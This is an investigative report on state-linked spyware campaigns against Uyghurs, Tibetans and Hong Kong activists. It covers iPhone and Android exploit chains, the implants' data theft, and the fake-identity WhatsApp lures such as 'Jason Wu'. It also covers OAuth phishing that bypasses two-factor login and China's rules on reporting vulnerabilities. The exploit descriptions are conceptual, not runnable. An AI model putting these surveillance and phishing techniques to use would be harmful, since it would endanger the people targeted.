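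The evidence for 2016 is weaker. The earliest of the seven browser exploits is nearly identical to a test that WebKit's developers published with their fix in March 2017, down to the variable names, so the hackers are very unlikely to have used that version in the autumn of 2016. Either they had an earlier browser exploit that Google didn't recover, or they put chain 1 on their websites later, for people with old software. An earlier exploit seems more likely, because in 2017 they would have had little reason to build a new kernel exploit for iOS versions that Apple had already replaced.

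The chains also leave gaps in coverage. None supports iOS 10.2, which was current from December 2016 until late March 2017. There may be another gap in the summer of 2018. Chain 3 stops working at iOS 11.4.1, released on 9 July 2018, and chain 4 begins with iOS 12.0, released on 17 September. Only chain 5 covers the ten weeks in between, and Beer called it "brand new" when the hackers switched to it from chain 4. If it was new then, they may have had nothing that summer that worked on an updated phone.

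These hackers could very likely break into up-to-date iPhones for much of the period from spring 2017 to January 2019, and probably in late 2016 as well. Somebody had to pay for five chains in about 28 months, and keep paying each time Apple patched a vulnerability.

### Browser flaws that other people had found

The hackers seem to have relied heavily on other people's work for the browser stage. A researcher known as lokihardt had reported four of the seven browser flaws to Apple through Project Zero. Another researcher, Linus Henze, had published an exploit for the last of the seven. The hackers fitted that flaw into the exploit they already had rather than copying Henze's whole method.

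Apple's way of releasing fixes made this easier. Fixes in WebKit's public code often come with a test that triggers the flaw. According to Groß's dates, some of which are estimates, all seven fixes were public 40 to 92 days before they reached iPhones. Groß thought that attackers with a working exploit for an older flaw would need only a few days to swap in a new flaw, and that this probably happened in at least some of these cases. They could then attack fully updated phones without finding a browser flaw themselves.

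Strictly speaking, these flaws would still be zero-days. But the term suggests a secret that an attacker discovered or paid a lot for, and some of them were available to anyone who followed WebKit's development.

The hackers apparently used the kernel flaw in chain 2 for months before Beer reported it to Apple on 30 October 2017. According to Azad, two public exploits, async_wake and v0rtex, later used the same flaw. This is one of the few documented cases in which hackers used an iPhone exploit against these communities before it became widely known. However, the researchers found the flaw independently, and nothing suggests that they learned of it from the attacks. The hackers took many of the techniques in chain 2 from conference slides and published jailbreaks.

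### Clever exploits, careless software

To use the flaw in chain 3, the hackers had to search about a million possible values for one that would make the phone run a useful fragment of code. Project Zero, which analysed the exploits, called the result "quite neat" and wondered how the hackers had found it. The same chain also has an ingenious way of making Apple's own software produce the malformed message that triggers the flaw.

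Other parts are clumsy. In chain 1, the hackers start around a hundred threads just to arrange the kernel's memory, a technique that Beer considered novel but "very fragile". They also seem to have missed the chance to use a nearly identical flaw in the same graphics driver, which Apple didn't fix until iOS 12. With small changes, chain 1 would have kept working for years. Chain 2 reads a value from the kernel and does nothing with it, which looks like a leftover from testing.

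The hackers improved their exploits over time. Unlike chain 1, chain 2 marks infected phones so that the exploit doesn't run twice. The code that chain 3 runs after exploiting its kernel flaw is almost entirely copied from chain 2, but uses a faster method for one step. Chain 3 also prepares dozens of system functions that it never uses, and Project Zero suspected that some were left over from earlier exploits that nobody has found.

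The best support in Google's analysis for the idea of a proving ground is that the developers spent two years building chains, seeing which ones were unreliable and replacing them, probably while using them on real people. This supports the idea only in the limited sense that the developers gained experience. At least chains 2 and 5 also sent a message to a server each time they succeeded, so the operators could have measured how well they worked. The operators would have wanted that information for ordinary spying too, so it doesn't show that practice was the purpose.

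### The implant

Beer's test, described earlier, showed the implant at work. The implant's code also shows what the people behind it wanted.

The implant first sends the phone number, the serial numbers of the phone and SIM card, the name the owner gave the phone, the model and the iOS version. It then uploads personal data, including the files of every installed app on a fixed list of 13: WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Viber, Skype, Voxer, Facebook, Twitter, Gmail, Outlook, Yahoo Mail and two Chinese mail apps, from Tencent and NetEase. Signal, another encrypted messenger, is not on the list, but the operators could request a list of everything on the phone and then the files of any or all apps.

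All 13 are communication apps, as one would expect if the aim was surveillance. The message to the server would have been enough to test the exploits.

Each messaging app keeps readable copies of its encrypted chats in a database on the phone. Other apps can't open that database, but the implant ran outside the sandbox with full privileges, so it could copy and upload the files. Beer opened the uploaded files with an ordinary database program and could read both sides of each conversation. One screenshot shows WhatsApp's notice that the chat is end-to-end encrypted, next to the text of the same chat in the stolen file. The implant stole chats from iMessage, Telegram and Google Hangouts in the same way.

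The hackers had also given the implant special permissions, which iOS checks even for programs with full privileges. One let it read every item in the keychain, including the passwords for all saved Wi-Fi networks. Another let it read the phone's location without asking the user, as long as location services were on.

The implant is surprisingly crude, considering what it took to install. Restarting the phone removes it. It has three commands, "dl", "shot" and "live", that do nothing useful. Its developers left in their debugging messages, which anyone could watch by connecting an infected phone to a Mac. The server's address is written into the program, so the operators would have lost contact with every infected phone if someone had blocked it. As far as anyone has reported, nobody noticed the implant's unencrypted uploads for two years.

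The contrast fits Patrick Wardle's guess that inexperienced operators had bought the exploits from someone more capable, but it doesn't prove him right. The implant was packed inside the same file as the kernel exploit, so whoever put the chains together had both. A single team can also be good at exploits and careless about everything else.

### The cost of watching one more person

Beer wanted people to think about the cost of monitoring "the n+1'th potential future dissident" when the government is already monitoring n others, rather than about the "million dollar dissident".

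The argument is easiest to see in a formula. If *F* is the cost of developing the chains and *v* the cost of handling the data from one more phone, then the average cost of watching *n* people is

average cost = *F*/*n* + *v*

The price of an exploit is part of *F*. Beer declined to say whether these chains were worth $1 million, $2 million or $20 million, and thought all three figures were low for the ability to watch a whole population. A price of $20 million would add $20,000 per person to *F*/*n* with 1,000 victims, or $200 with 100,000. These victim counts are illustrative, since Google estimated visits to the websites and did not count infected phones. However expensive the exploits were, the cost of adding one more person is still *v*.

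*F* also grows more slowly than the number of chains. Chain 3 cost less to build than it would have without chain 2, because the developers could reuse much of chain 2 and had to get around each new defence only once. Project Zero described this, too, in terms of marginal costs.

This argument has limits. Someone who knows Uyghur has to read or at least search the messages, so *v* is not zero. Apple's updates forced the developers to keep spending money on new chains. Every additional visitor also raised the risk of discovery, as the earlier calculation showed. Beer's reasoning works best for a government that already has people to process the data and regards a whole ethnic group as suspect. For a criminal gang, or a government interested in a handful of people, the "million dollar dissident" may still be the better model.

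Nothing in the exploits was specific to Uyghurs. They checked the phone's model and software, and would have worked equally well on the same model owned by an engineer in California. Project Zero did not report any use of them against technology companies, but Beer wrote that this campaign was a failure for the attackers, because Google had caught it, and that there were almost certainly others nobody had seen yet.

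## Autumn 2019: the Uyghur websites, the Tibetan WhatsApp messages and the dispute over scale

Google's post of 29 August 2019 did not identify the infected websites or their readers. Journalists reported much of this over the next three days. 9to5Mac cited a TechCrunch report that the attack was state-backed, probably came from China and targeted Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A day later, Forbes reported that the same websites had also attacked Android phones and Windows computers, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Computing's *Chinese authorities behind two-year old iOS hack* also cites Forbes as reporting that the hackers had adapted the attacks over two years to the devices Uyghurs were using.

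The websites also infected people who were not Uyghurs. Google listed the pages in its search results, so anyone could land on one by accident. TechCrunch's sources said the FBI had asked Google to remove the sites from those results, according to MacRumors (2019).

All of this came from unnamed sources. Sophos (2019), a British security firm, warned that nobody could verify it, but noted that Google, Microsoft and Apple seemed unwilling to deny it. On 6 September, Apple's *A message about iOS security* (2019) confirmed the central point, that the infected websites carried content related to the Uyghur community.

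### Eleven websites

Volexity, a security firm in Washington, published its own findings on 2 September. It had found at least 11 compromised Uyghur and East Turkistan websites, including the Uighur Times, the Turkistan Press, Turkistan TV and the Uyghur Academy, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers uncover malicious sites targeting China’s Uighur population*. The Next Web's *Surveillance campaign targeting Uyghur Muslims affected not just iOS, but Android too* (2019) noted that some of the break-ins went back at least four years. Volexity's head, Steven Adair, said someone looking for Uyghur news would find nearly all the sites compromised, according to KoDDoS's *Chinese Government Hacked iPhones and Android devices to Hack and Monitor Uyghurs*.

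The hackers had installed Scanbox, a profiling tool that can also record what visitors type, on several sites. They used some pages to attack Android phones and install spyware that collected each phone's number, location and identifiers. They also set up lookalike web addresses for Google, the Turkistan Times and the Uyghur Academy, and tried to trick visitors into granting access to their Gmail accounts.

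To read victims' Google mail, the hackers used OAuth, a standard that lets people connect an outside app to an account without giving the app their password. The victim logs in to the real Google, with a second factor if she uses one, and then approves an app that looks harmless but lets the hackers read her mail. CERT-EU's *Large scale and powerful cyber surveillance by China* (2019), a memo by the EU institutions' computer-security team, points out that two-factor login doesn't stop this attack.

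China's national web filter blocked all the compromised sites that Volexity found. Volexity concluded that the hackers could reach mostly people outside the country, which doesn't fit TechCrunch's description of the targets as Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Volexity's reasoning is more convincing, because a reader in Xinjiang would have needed a way around the filter, and police there could simply take a phone and search it.

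Volexity attributed the attacks to at least two Chinese groups. It called one of them Evil Eye and did not identify the other.

### "Jason Wu" of Amnesty International

Citizen Lab published the third investigation on 24 September 2019. The case began in November 2018, when members of Tibetan groups reported suspicious WhatsApp messages to TibCERT. With their consent, TibCERT shared samples with Citizen Lab, which named the sender POISON CARP.

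Citizen Lab counted 15 attempts to hack Tibetans through WhatsApp messages between 11 and 14 November 2018, and two more in April and May 2019. The targets worked for the Dalai Lama's private office, the Central Tibetan Administration, the exile parliament and Tibetan human rights groups, and most held senior positions. The hackers posed as seven invented people, including journalists, volunteers and tourists, all with Hong Kong phone numbers. Twelve of the 17 attempts contained links to an iPhone exploit.

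On 13 November, a senior staff member of a human rights group heard from "Jason Wu", who claimed to head the refugee group at Amnesty International's Hong Kong branch. Amnesty does not seem to have employed anyone of that name. Once the staff member replied, "Wu" brought up a recent self-immolation in Tibet and asked for help checking social media posts about it, supposedly for an Amnesty report. "Wu" then sent a shortened link.

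The staff member opened the link, which led to a server that checked the visitor's browser and operating system. An iPhone running iOS 11.0 to 11.4 would have received a page that filled the screen with a harmless web page and loaded the exploits in an invisible frame. Citizen Lab tried other kinds of devices, and the server sent them all straight to the harmless page. The staff member's iPhone ran iOS 12.0.1, so the attack failed.

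"Wu" kept chatting and sent more exploit links, perhaps because the operators could see that they had not infected the phone. Several hours later, "Wu" wrote that contacts at the Central Tibetan Administration had confirmed the self-immolation, possibly to make the conversation look innocent.

On an older phone, the attack should have continued without another tap. The browser and server would first have agreed on an encryption key, so that nobody could recover the exploits from recorded network traffic. The hackers based this step on IronSquirrel, a project that the security researcher Zoltan Balazs developed in 2017. A browser exploit would have run next, followed by chain 3's sandbox escape and kernel exploit, and finally an implant that uploaded the phone's location, contacts, call history, text messages and data from seven apps. This sequence is partly a reconstruction from the code.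 Citizen Lab tried the chain on an iPhone SE running iOS 11.4 but could not infect the phone.

The operators did not always know what phone a target had. One, posing as a New York Times reporter named "Lucy Leung", sent the iPhone link to another employee of the same organisation and kept asking the target to open it. The target opened it on an Android phone, and nothing happened. The operator then sent a link to an Android exploit.

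In eight of the 15 attempts in November, the target remembered opening the link. That is a high rate for a community with ten years' experience of malicious email. Citizen Lab attributed it partly to the long, friendly chats and partly to Tibetans not expecting such attacks on their phones. None of the eight attempts succeeded, because the phones were not running vulnerable software versions.

There may have been other victims, because Citizen Lab could check only the phones of people who had come forward. The shortened iPhone links had received 140 clicks by September 2019, but that total may include repeat clicks by the same person and the researchers' own visits.

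In May 2019 the hackers wrote again to a member of the Tibetan parliament who had received iPhone exploit links the previous November. The message asked the member to confirm a news story and included two links. One led to an app called Energy Mail, which requested access to the target's Gmail through OAuth. The app had its own website, possibly to reassure anyone who checked. The other link led to the Android exploits.

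### Exploits that other people had written

Citizen Lab called the Android exploit kit and its spyware MOONSHINE because the developers had named the components after alcoholic drinks. The kit had eight exploits for Chrome and chose one according to the version on the visitor's phone.

| Chrome versions | Flaw | Likely source of the exploit code |
|---|---|---|
| 39 to 40, 42 to 49 | CVE-2016-1646 | Kai Kang of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, on GitHub |
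| 50 | CVE-2016-5198 | Unknown, but shares much of its code with the exploit above |
| 51 to 55 | CVE-2017-5030 | Unknown |
| 56 to 58 | CVE-2017-5070 | Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360's Vulcan Team, on GitHub |
| 62 to 63 | CVE-2018-6065 | Mark Brand of Google's Project Zero, on Chrome's bug tracker |
| 68 to 69 | CVE-2018-17463 | Unknown |
| 70 | CVE-2018-17480 | Unknown |
| 71 to 73 | CVE-2019-5825 | Exodus Intelligence, a security firm, on its blog |

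At least four of the eight exploits were copies of code that researchers had put online. Anyone could download the code, so this does not implicate the researchers. Two of the four researchers worked for Chinese companies, and one of these two, Qixun Zhao, was also among the people Apple credited with finding the kernel flaw in chain 5.

Citizen Lab found no zero-days in the campaign, though the last exploit in the table comes closest to being one. Exodus had noticed that Chrome's developers had fixed a flaw in the public source code but had not yet sent the fix to users, and it published a working exploit before they did. As with WebKit, hackers could attack fully updated browsers without discovering a flaw themselves.

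MOONSHINE also skipped two steps that the iPhone chains required, breaking out of the sandbox and taking over the kernel. It tried to make the phone open the malicious page in the Facebook app's built-in browser. A successful exploit then ran inside Facebook and replaced one of the app's rarely used files with the spyware, which started whenever the user opened Facebook. The spyware had the same permissions as the app, which for many people included access to the camera, microphone and location.

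Citizen Lab infected a test device to see what the operators' server would do. The server sent two sets of add-ons, which could take photos and screenshots, record sound and copy text messages, contacts and call logs. It then requested the device's messages, location, contacts and call log. The device refused each request because nobody had given the app permission. The method required few resources and was hard to detect, but the operators could have met the same refusals on a real target's phone.

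### What ties the three investigations together

The strongest link is between the Tibetan messages and the iPhone chains Google found. Apple confirmed to Citizen Lab that the sandbox escape and kernel exploit used in the Tibetan attack were identical to those in chain 3. The browser exploit also appeared to match one Google had found, and the implant looked like an earlier version of the one Beer had tested.

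A web domain connects the Tibetan messages to the Uyghur websites that Volexity reported on. The domain served POISON CARP's iPhone exploits and also appeared in the code of a compromised Uyghur site. *IoC extracted from volexity.com blog post Digital Crackdown* (jipegit, 2019) lists it among Volexity's technical evidence. A shared domain is better evidence of a common operator than a shared exploit, because an exploit can be sold to several customers, while whoever controls a domain decides what it serves.

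Volexity had only circumstantial evidence of a connection to Google's case, and wrote of "possible ties". Three of Evil Eye's domains went offline shortly after Google published its post, and most of the malicious scripts disappeared from the Uyghur websites around the same time. The operators in Google's case would react this way to being exposed, but so might a different group that was worried about being found next.

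Citizen Lab concluded that the three campaigns probably came from one operator or a closely coordinated group that shared resources. The second possibility fits some of the details better. The staff member who talked to "Jason Wu" was using iOS 12.0.1, which chain 4 could attack, and Apple did not fix chain 4's flaws until the following February. A team with access to all five chains could have infected the phone, unless it was one of the newest models or the hackers had not finished chain 4 by mid-November. The operators instead sent a chain that had not worked on updated iPhones for four months.

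Their implant was out of date or unfinished too. The operators could send it only a list of apps to copy data from, whereas the version Google described handled a range of commands. By default, their implant copied data from seven apps instead of 13. It also contained unused code for finding ProtonMail data.

The people who wrote to the Tibetans may have received only older tools from a supplier or another team. Or a single team may have had all the tools but held back its best exploits because the Tibetans were likely to forward them to researchers, as they did with the ones they received.

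The Android evidence does not settle the matter. Citizen Lab found no code or servers shared by MOONSHINE and the iPhone tools. It attributed both to POISON CARP only because the same false identities sent them. It described MOONSHINE as new three weeks after Volexity published its findings on Android spyware, so the two organisations apparently saw different programs. Lookout (2022) found updated versions of MOONSHINE being used against Uyghurs.

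### Who was behind the attacks

None of the three investigations named a government agency or company. The case for a Chinese state customer rested mainly on the choice of victims and the cost. It is hard to think of another customer who would pay for zero-days to read the messages of both Uyghur news readers and Tibetan officials. CERT-EU considered it almost certain that state-sponsored hackers were involved, but its memo relied on public reports, so it is not independent evidence.

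Later work strengthened the attribution. SecurityWeek reported that Evil Eye stopped after the exposure and returned to previously compromised Uyghur websites in January 2020, this time using IronSquirrel. Because IronSquirrel is free to download, its use alone only weakly links the group to POISON CARP. Facebook's *Taking Action Against Hackers in China* (2021) described the group using fake journalists, students and human rights advocates as well as infected websites, much as POISON CARP had. A 2023 conference summary published by LABScon called Evil Eye "Chinese state-backed" and tied it to the Uyghur campaigns of 2019 and 2020. By 2025, Citizen Lab was describing the three discoveries as a single Chinese hacking campaign. Files leaked from I-Soon in 2024 also linked POISON CARP to that contractor.

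The Chinese government denied responsibility for related attacks on telecommunications networks in countries such as Turkey and Kazakhstan. In a statement quoted by BlackBerry, a ministry said that China opposed all forms of internet attack.

### Apple's objections

In a statement on 6 September, Apple disputed Google's account of the attack's scale and duration. It said the attack was "narrowly focused", affected fewer than a dozen websites, and lasted roughly two months rather than two years. It accused Google of frightening all iPhone users by giving a false impression of mass exploitation. Google replied that it stood by its research, which it said was written to focus on technical aspects, according to MacRumors' *Apple Disputes Some Details of Google's Project Zero Report on iOS Security* (2019).

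The two accounts are compatible on breadth. Beer had written of a "small collection" of websites and of "certain communities", which is consistent with fewer than a dozen Uyghur sites. Apple was right that most iPhone owners had never been in danger, and Beer's phrase "en masse" suggested otherwise. But Apple also quoted Beer selectively. His phrase about monitoring "entire populations in real time" came from a passage about how much such a capability would be worth, not what the hackers had done. The attack used nearly every Uyghur news site and didn't select among visitors, so it was broad for people who read Uyghur news.

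The length of the campaign matters more, because it determines how many people the hackers could have reached. At 5,000 visits a week, which is consistent with Google's estimate of "thousands", the sites would have had about 45,000 visits in two months and about 520,000 in two years. Many of these would be repeat visits.

Google inferred its two-year estimate from the age of the code. Apple said that "all evidence" pointed to two months, but published none of it. Citizen Lab's findings make Apple's figure look too short for the campaign as a whole. POISON CARP was already sending chain 3 to Tibetans on 11 November 2018, almost twelve weeks before Google reported the flaws behind chain 4. Citizen Lab told Apple about this in November 2018. Chain 3 was already obsolete by then, and the hackers would have had little reason to build it after July 2018.

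Apple's claim concerned only the websites, so a Tibetan WhatsApp message does not refute it. The sites that Google found may have served exploits for only two months. But Google's figure is probably closer to the length of the whole effort, because it is hard to believe that someone kept rebuilding iPhone exploits for more than two years and used them for two months. Nobody has published a log that shows infections in 2016 or 2017, however.

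A smaller disagreement, over when Apple learned of the flaws, can be resolved. Apple said that it had fixed them ten days after learning of them and was already working on them when Google called. The fix came on 7 February, so Apple would have learned of the flaws on 28 January, four days before Google's report. This fits the fact that Apple credited an anonymous researcher alongside Google's.

Rene Ritchie also criticized Google in iMore's *How Google's Project Zero ended up attacking all iPhone users* (2019), arguing that it had turned the affair into a story about iPhones alone by omitting the websites and the attacks on other systems. Omitting the Android attacks looked bad because Google makes Android, although it is unclear whether Project Zero knew about them. Leaving out the websites probably did more harm, because millions of iPhone owners worried needlessly and the sites' regular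 readers had to wait for journalists and Volexity to tell them they were at risk.

### New exploits for Uyghurs, old ones for Tibetans

The iPhone case is good evidence that exploits appear against these communities first. When Google found chain 4 on the infected websites, Apple had not yet fixed two of the flaws the chain exploited, and nobody has reported an earlier attack that used them on anyone else, though there may have been one that was never made public.

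By contrast, the hackers sent Tibetans an iPhone chain four months after Apple had fixed it, and Android exploits partly copied from published code. If the dates of the iPhone chains are right, the hackers had used the same iPhone chain, chain 3, against Uyghurs while it was still a zero-day. The claim that the diasporas were targeted first therefore holds only for Uyghurs and for one set of tools.

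Citizen Lab came close to saying that the attackers intended to use civil society as a testing ground. It warned that spyware "honed with the unwitting aid of civil society targets" also endangers everyone else. The two versions of the implant support the idea that it was honed this way. Someone used, or at least tried to use, an unfinished version on Tibetans, and a more capable version later appeared on the Uyghur websites. The operators may well have learned from each attempt.

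But the operators could develop a tool while using it without having chosen their victims for that purpose. The improvements to the implant also served surveillance, because they let the operators take data from more apps, including WeChat. POISON CARP's behaviour is even harder to explain as practice. Someone testing an exploit does not need to spend hours discussing a self-immolation with a target after the exploit has failed on the target's phone, or to return six months later and ask a member of parliament for access to Gmail, which requires no exploit.

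## 2018 to 2021: contest exploits, published research and the Hong Kong watering hole

### The prize-winning flaw in chain 5

On 17 November 2018, Qixun Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, won $200,000 at the Tianfu Cup, a new hacking contest in China. He took control of an iPhone through a web page, using an exploit chain named Chaos. Chaos relied on the same kernel flaw as chain 5, which hackers used on the infected Uyghur websites. Apple fixed the flaw on 22 January 2019.

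Beer called the case a "three way collision", because Brandon Azad of Project Zero had also found the flaw and reported it to Apple on 6 December. Beer thought the flaw was very easy to find, so the hackers could have discovered it without help from Zhao.

The code makes this less likely. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs thousands of different vouchers, and the kernel won't create a new voucher if an identical one already exists. Azad solved this by storing a different number in each voucher. Zhao and the hackers both used another type of voucher, which is always unique, and requested it with identical settings. Shared code seems more likely than coincidence.

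The US government reached a firmer conclusion, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*. US officials used surveillance to detect the exploit being used against Uyghurs and collected it in full, and it matched Zhao's. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had received the exploit soon after the contest. They told Apple, which had been tracking the attack independently and had also concluded that the two exploits were the same. The US has not published its evidence, the magazine's account relies on unnamed sources, and Apple and Google declined to comment.

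Zhao denied any involvement. According to Threatpost, Zhao could not remember who had received the code after the contest, and suggested that the hackers had probably used it only after Apple's fix. If Zhao's code was public by then, anyone could have copied it, which would explain the identical settings without Zhao's involvement.

But it would have left the hackers very little time. Google reported the flaws in chain 4 to Apple on 1 February, ten days after the fix, and the hackers had probably moved on to chain 5 by then. MIT Technology Review also noted that the time between the contest and the fix matches the "roughly two months" Apple gave for the whole attack. If Apple was counting only the use of chain 5, that would explain much of its disagreement with Google over how long the campaign lasted.

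The hackers probably had Zhao's exploit, or a close copy of its kernel part, before Apple fixed the flaw. They seem to have found the browser part elsewhere. Groß matched it to a flaw that WebKit's developers had fixed in their public code on 16 November, the day before Zhao won. He thought another team might have demonstrated this flaw at a different contest, Mobile Pwn2Own, that autumn.

### How the state could have obtained it

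Until 2018, Chinese researchers took many of their best exploits to Pwn2Own, an international contest whose organisers pass every flaw to the company that can fix it. One of the organisers told Bloomberg (republished by Insurance Journal, 2025) that Chinese companies won the contest's overall title, "Master of Pwn", every time from its introduction in 2016 until they stopped competing.

Some influential people in China thought this was a waste. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360 and a member of a political advisory body, complained that nobody could use a flaw once it had become public. He wanted the researchers and their knowledge to "stay in China", where the flaws would keep their "strategic value". The authorities had already started to tighten control. In 2016 they closed Wooyun, the country's best-known website for reporting flaws, and arrested its founder, according to BuzzFeed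 News.

No Chinese team competed at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2018. Accounts differ on when China's ban on competing there began. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) dates it to 2017 and attributes it to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. In June 2018 the ministry and the Communist Party's cybersecurity commission issued a notice on security contests and researchers' participation in them. New America published an English translation, *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)*. Under a 2018 regulation, anyone who found a flaw for a Chinese contest had to report it to the government first.

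Zhao won the Tianfu Cup a few months later. If the organisers followed the regulation, the government had his exploit before Apple did, without anyone having to steal it or buy it secretly.

How the code then reached the hackers is less certain. Someone at the contest or at Qihoo 360 could also have passed it to them directly. The best evidence that the police passed contest exploits to contractors comes from I-Soon's leaked chats. In one, employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a researcher at the Atlantic Council who studied the chats, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chat shows that people at I-Soon thought the ministry had such flaws to give, but it does not prove that they received any.

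### INSOMNIA

Evil Eye returned to the Uyghur websites in January 2020, a little over four months after Google's post, and exploited a WebKit flaw on iPhones running iOS 12.3, 12.3.1 or 12.3.2, SecurityWeek reported. Apple had fixed the flaw in iOS 12.4 the previous July, so the attack could infect only iPhones whose owners had not updated them for about six months.

All three vulnerable versions came out before the exposure, so the hackers may have written the exploit in the early summer of 2019, while those versions were current. They would then have had a working zero-day when Google was preparing its post, and would only have needed new servers afterwards. That could explain how they returned only four months after losing their exploits and servers. They could also have waited for Apple's fix and worked backwards from it. In either case, they had no exploit in January 2020 that worked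 on an updated phone, or chose not to use one.

Volexity named the implant INSOMNIA and considered it a new version of the one from 2019. According to The Hacker News (2020), it ran with full privileges and collected contacts, the phone's location and data from messaging and email apps, including Signal, WeChat and ProtonMail. Like its predecessor, it could also take the keychain.

The 2019 implant did not copy data from Signal or ProtonMail by default, but INSOMNIA could steal ProtonMail data and images sent through Signal. Security Affairs reported that Volexity thought the hackers had added these apps because more Uyghurs were using them. A team with a standing order to read Uyghurs' messages would make such a change, which resembles the quick switch to KakaoTalk in early 2013.

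The hackers had also fixed a weakness in how their implant communicated. The 2019 implant had sent everything unencrypted, as Beer had pointed out publicly. MITRE ATT&CK's *INSOMNIA* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists encrypted web requests as the newer implant's means of communication. On this point, the hackers may have learned more from Google's disclosure than from their own attacks.

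### Two exploit chains on Hong Kong websites

In late August 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group found a watering hole on the websites of a Hong Kong media outlet and a prominent pro-democracy labour and political group. In *Analyzing a watering hole campaign using macOS exploits*, Hernandez (2021) describes two frames that the attackers had inserted into the pages, one loading exploits for iPhones and the other for Macs.

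Google recovered only the first stage of the iPhone chain, an exploit for a Safari flaw from 2019. The attackers delivered it with a framework based on IronSquirrel, as POISON CARP and Evil Eye had done. Without the later stages, it is impossible to tell which iPhones the attackers could take over or what they would have installed.

The Mac chain was complete, and it is relevant to phones because iPhones and Macs share much of their browser and kernel code. The first stage exploited a WebKit flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2021. The second used CVE-2021-30869, a kernel flaw involving ports, the channels through which programs communicate with one another and with the kernel. The kernel gives each port a type, which determines what a program can do with it. The flaw let the attackers change the type of an ordinary port so the kernel treated it as a privileged one. They could then impersonate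 trusted parts of the system and install their implant with full privileges. They also removed the mark that makes a Mac ask its user before opening downloaded software.

Google ran the exploit on several versions of macOS to find out whether it was a zero-day. It worked on fully updated Catalina but crashed on the newer Big Sur, where Apple had added a general protection. So it was a zero-day only on an older system that Apple still supported. Apple fixed the flaw on 23 September.

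Chinese researchers had already described the flaw in public. Pangu Lab, a security research group, presented what seems to be the same exploit at a conference in April 2021 and again in July. ESET (2022), a Slovak security firm that had been investigating the attack separately, identified the April speakers as Xinru Chi and Tielei Wang. It found that the attackers' code for changing a port's type worked the same way as a function Wang had shown in July.

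The attackers could have copied the exploit from the talks, obtained it from someone who knew about it earlier, or developed it themselves. The flaw was a variant of one that attackers had exploited on iPhones in 2020 and that Beer had analysed, so a skilled team had other material to start from. The simplest explanation is that they copied it from the talks, which would not implicate the speakers. The talks also gave Apple more than five months' warning, if it knew about them.

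### MACMA and DazzleSpy

The attackers continued after Apple fixed the flaw, although the exploit then worked only on Macs whose owners had not installed the update. ESET found that they had infected the subscribers' pages of D100, a pro-democracy online radio station, from 30 September, a week after the fix, to 4 November. They also set up a fake activist website, at an address registered on 19 October, with the slogan "Liberate Hong Kong, the revolution of our times" on its home page.

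Google and ESET recovered different implants. Google's, known as MACMA, could record sound, log keystrokes, capture the screen and run commands. Google listed a sample of it from 2019, about two years before this attack. The implant from the D100 site, which ESET named DazzleSpy, could search and copy files and let an operator control the Mac's screen and mouse remotely. Both teams' lists of malicious addresses include the same fake Amnesty website for Hong Kong, so the two implants probably came from one operation, or from two that shared a server.

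DazzleSpy was partly unfinished. Its functions for recovering deleted files apparently didn't work. It could steal the Mac's stored passwords only on versions before macOS 10.14.4, but the page ESET examined attacked only version 10.15.2 or later, so this function was useless on any computer infected through that page. The attackers may have built DazzleSpy earlier for other targets, or added a published exploit without checking whether they needed it.

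The attack was much smaller than the one on the Uyghur websites. The attackers' server numbered each attempt to exploit a Mac, and the count was in the 200s when Google obtained the chain.

Google judged the attackers to be well resourced and probably backed by a state, but didn't name one. ESET found error messages in Chinese, a function that converted the time on each victim's computer to Chinese time, and the user name "wangping" in the code. Somebody could fake such clues, though they fit the choice of targets. ESET also noticed similarities to the LightSpy campaign against Hong Kong iPhone users in 2020, but could not confirm that the same group was responsible. The attackers' use of IronSquirrel and Amnesty's name resembles POISON CARP, but anyone could have copied either.

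The browser exploit for Macs also contained code for iPhones, including the iPhone XS and later models, which the attackers had disabled. The XS and later models have the chip protection that stopped all five of the 2019 chains. Somebody had apparently worked on getting past it, but ESET did not find a working exploit for these phones.

### The 48-hour rule

China extended mandatory reporting beyond contests in September 2021. Under the new regulations, companies doing business in China must report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. They must also report flaws that independent researchers disclose to them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not release code that shows how to exploit it.

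According to Cary and Del Rosso, the ministry must share the reports with the police and with China's national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. They found that the organisations with access to that database include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. A contractor for the Chinese military that has been connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem also has access.

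The best evidence that Chinese intelligence uses reported flaws predates the rule. The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database, to which companies contribute flaws. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future compared publication dates and found signs that the ministry was delaying the publication of serious flaws, probably so that its hackers could use them first. The ministry later removed the historical data from its website. By 2023, 151 companies were supporting this database. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies must together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Outsiders cannot count the actual submissions.

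The evidence about the 2021 rule itself is weaker. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso note that Microsoft had less than a year of data. They also found that one public Chinese database, for flaws in industrial control systems, fell from a few hundred entries a year to ten in 2022. Chinese researchers presumably kept finding such flaws, so the reports may have stayed with the government. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

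China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the regulations are meant to prevent leaks and explicitly support reporting flaws to the makers, including foreign ones. A shared database could also help Chinese security companies detect attacks before a fix is available. Greg Austin, who has advised governments on China's cyber policy, noted that American intelligence agencies also keep flaws secret to attack other countries, and said "China's the same". The comparison is fair with regard to hoarding, but the National Security Agency can't order an American researcher to hand over a flaw.

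No published case traces a flaw from a mandatory report to a Uyghur's or Tibetan's phone. The reporting rule can't explain the two best-documented cases, because it took effect after hackers had used Zhao's exploit and Google had found the Hong Kong watering hole. The rule probably gives the state more flaws, and sooner, but the evidence doesn't show who gets hacked with them.

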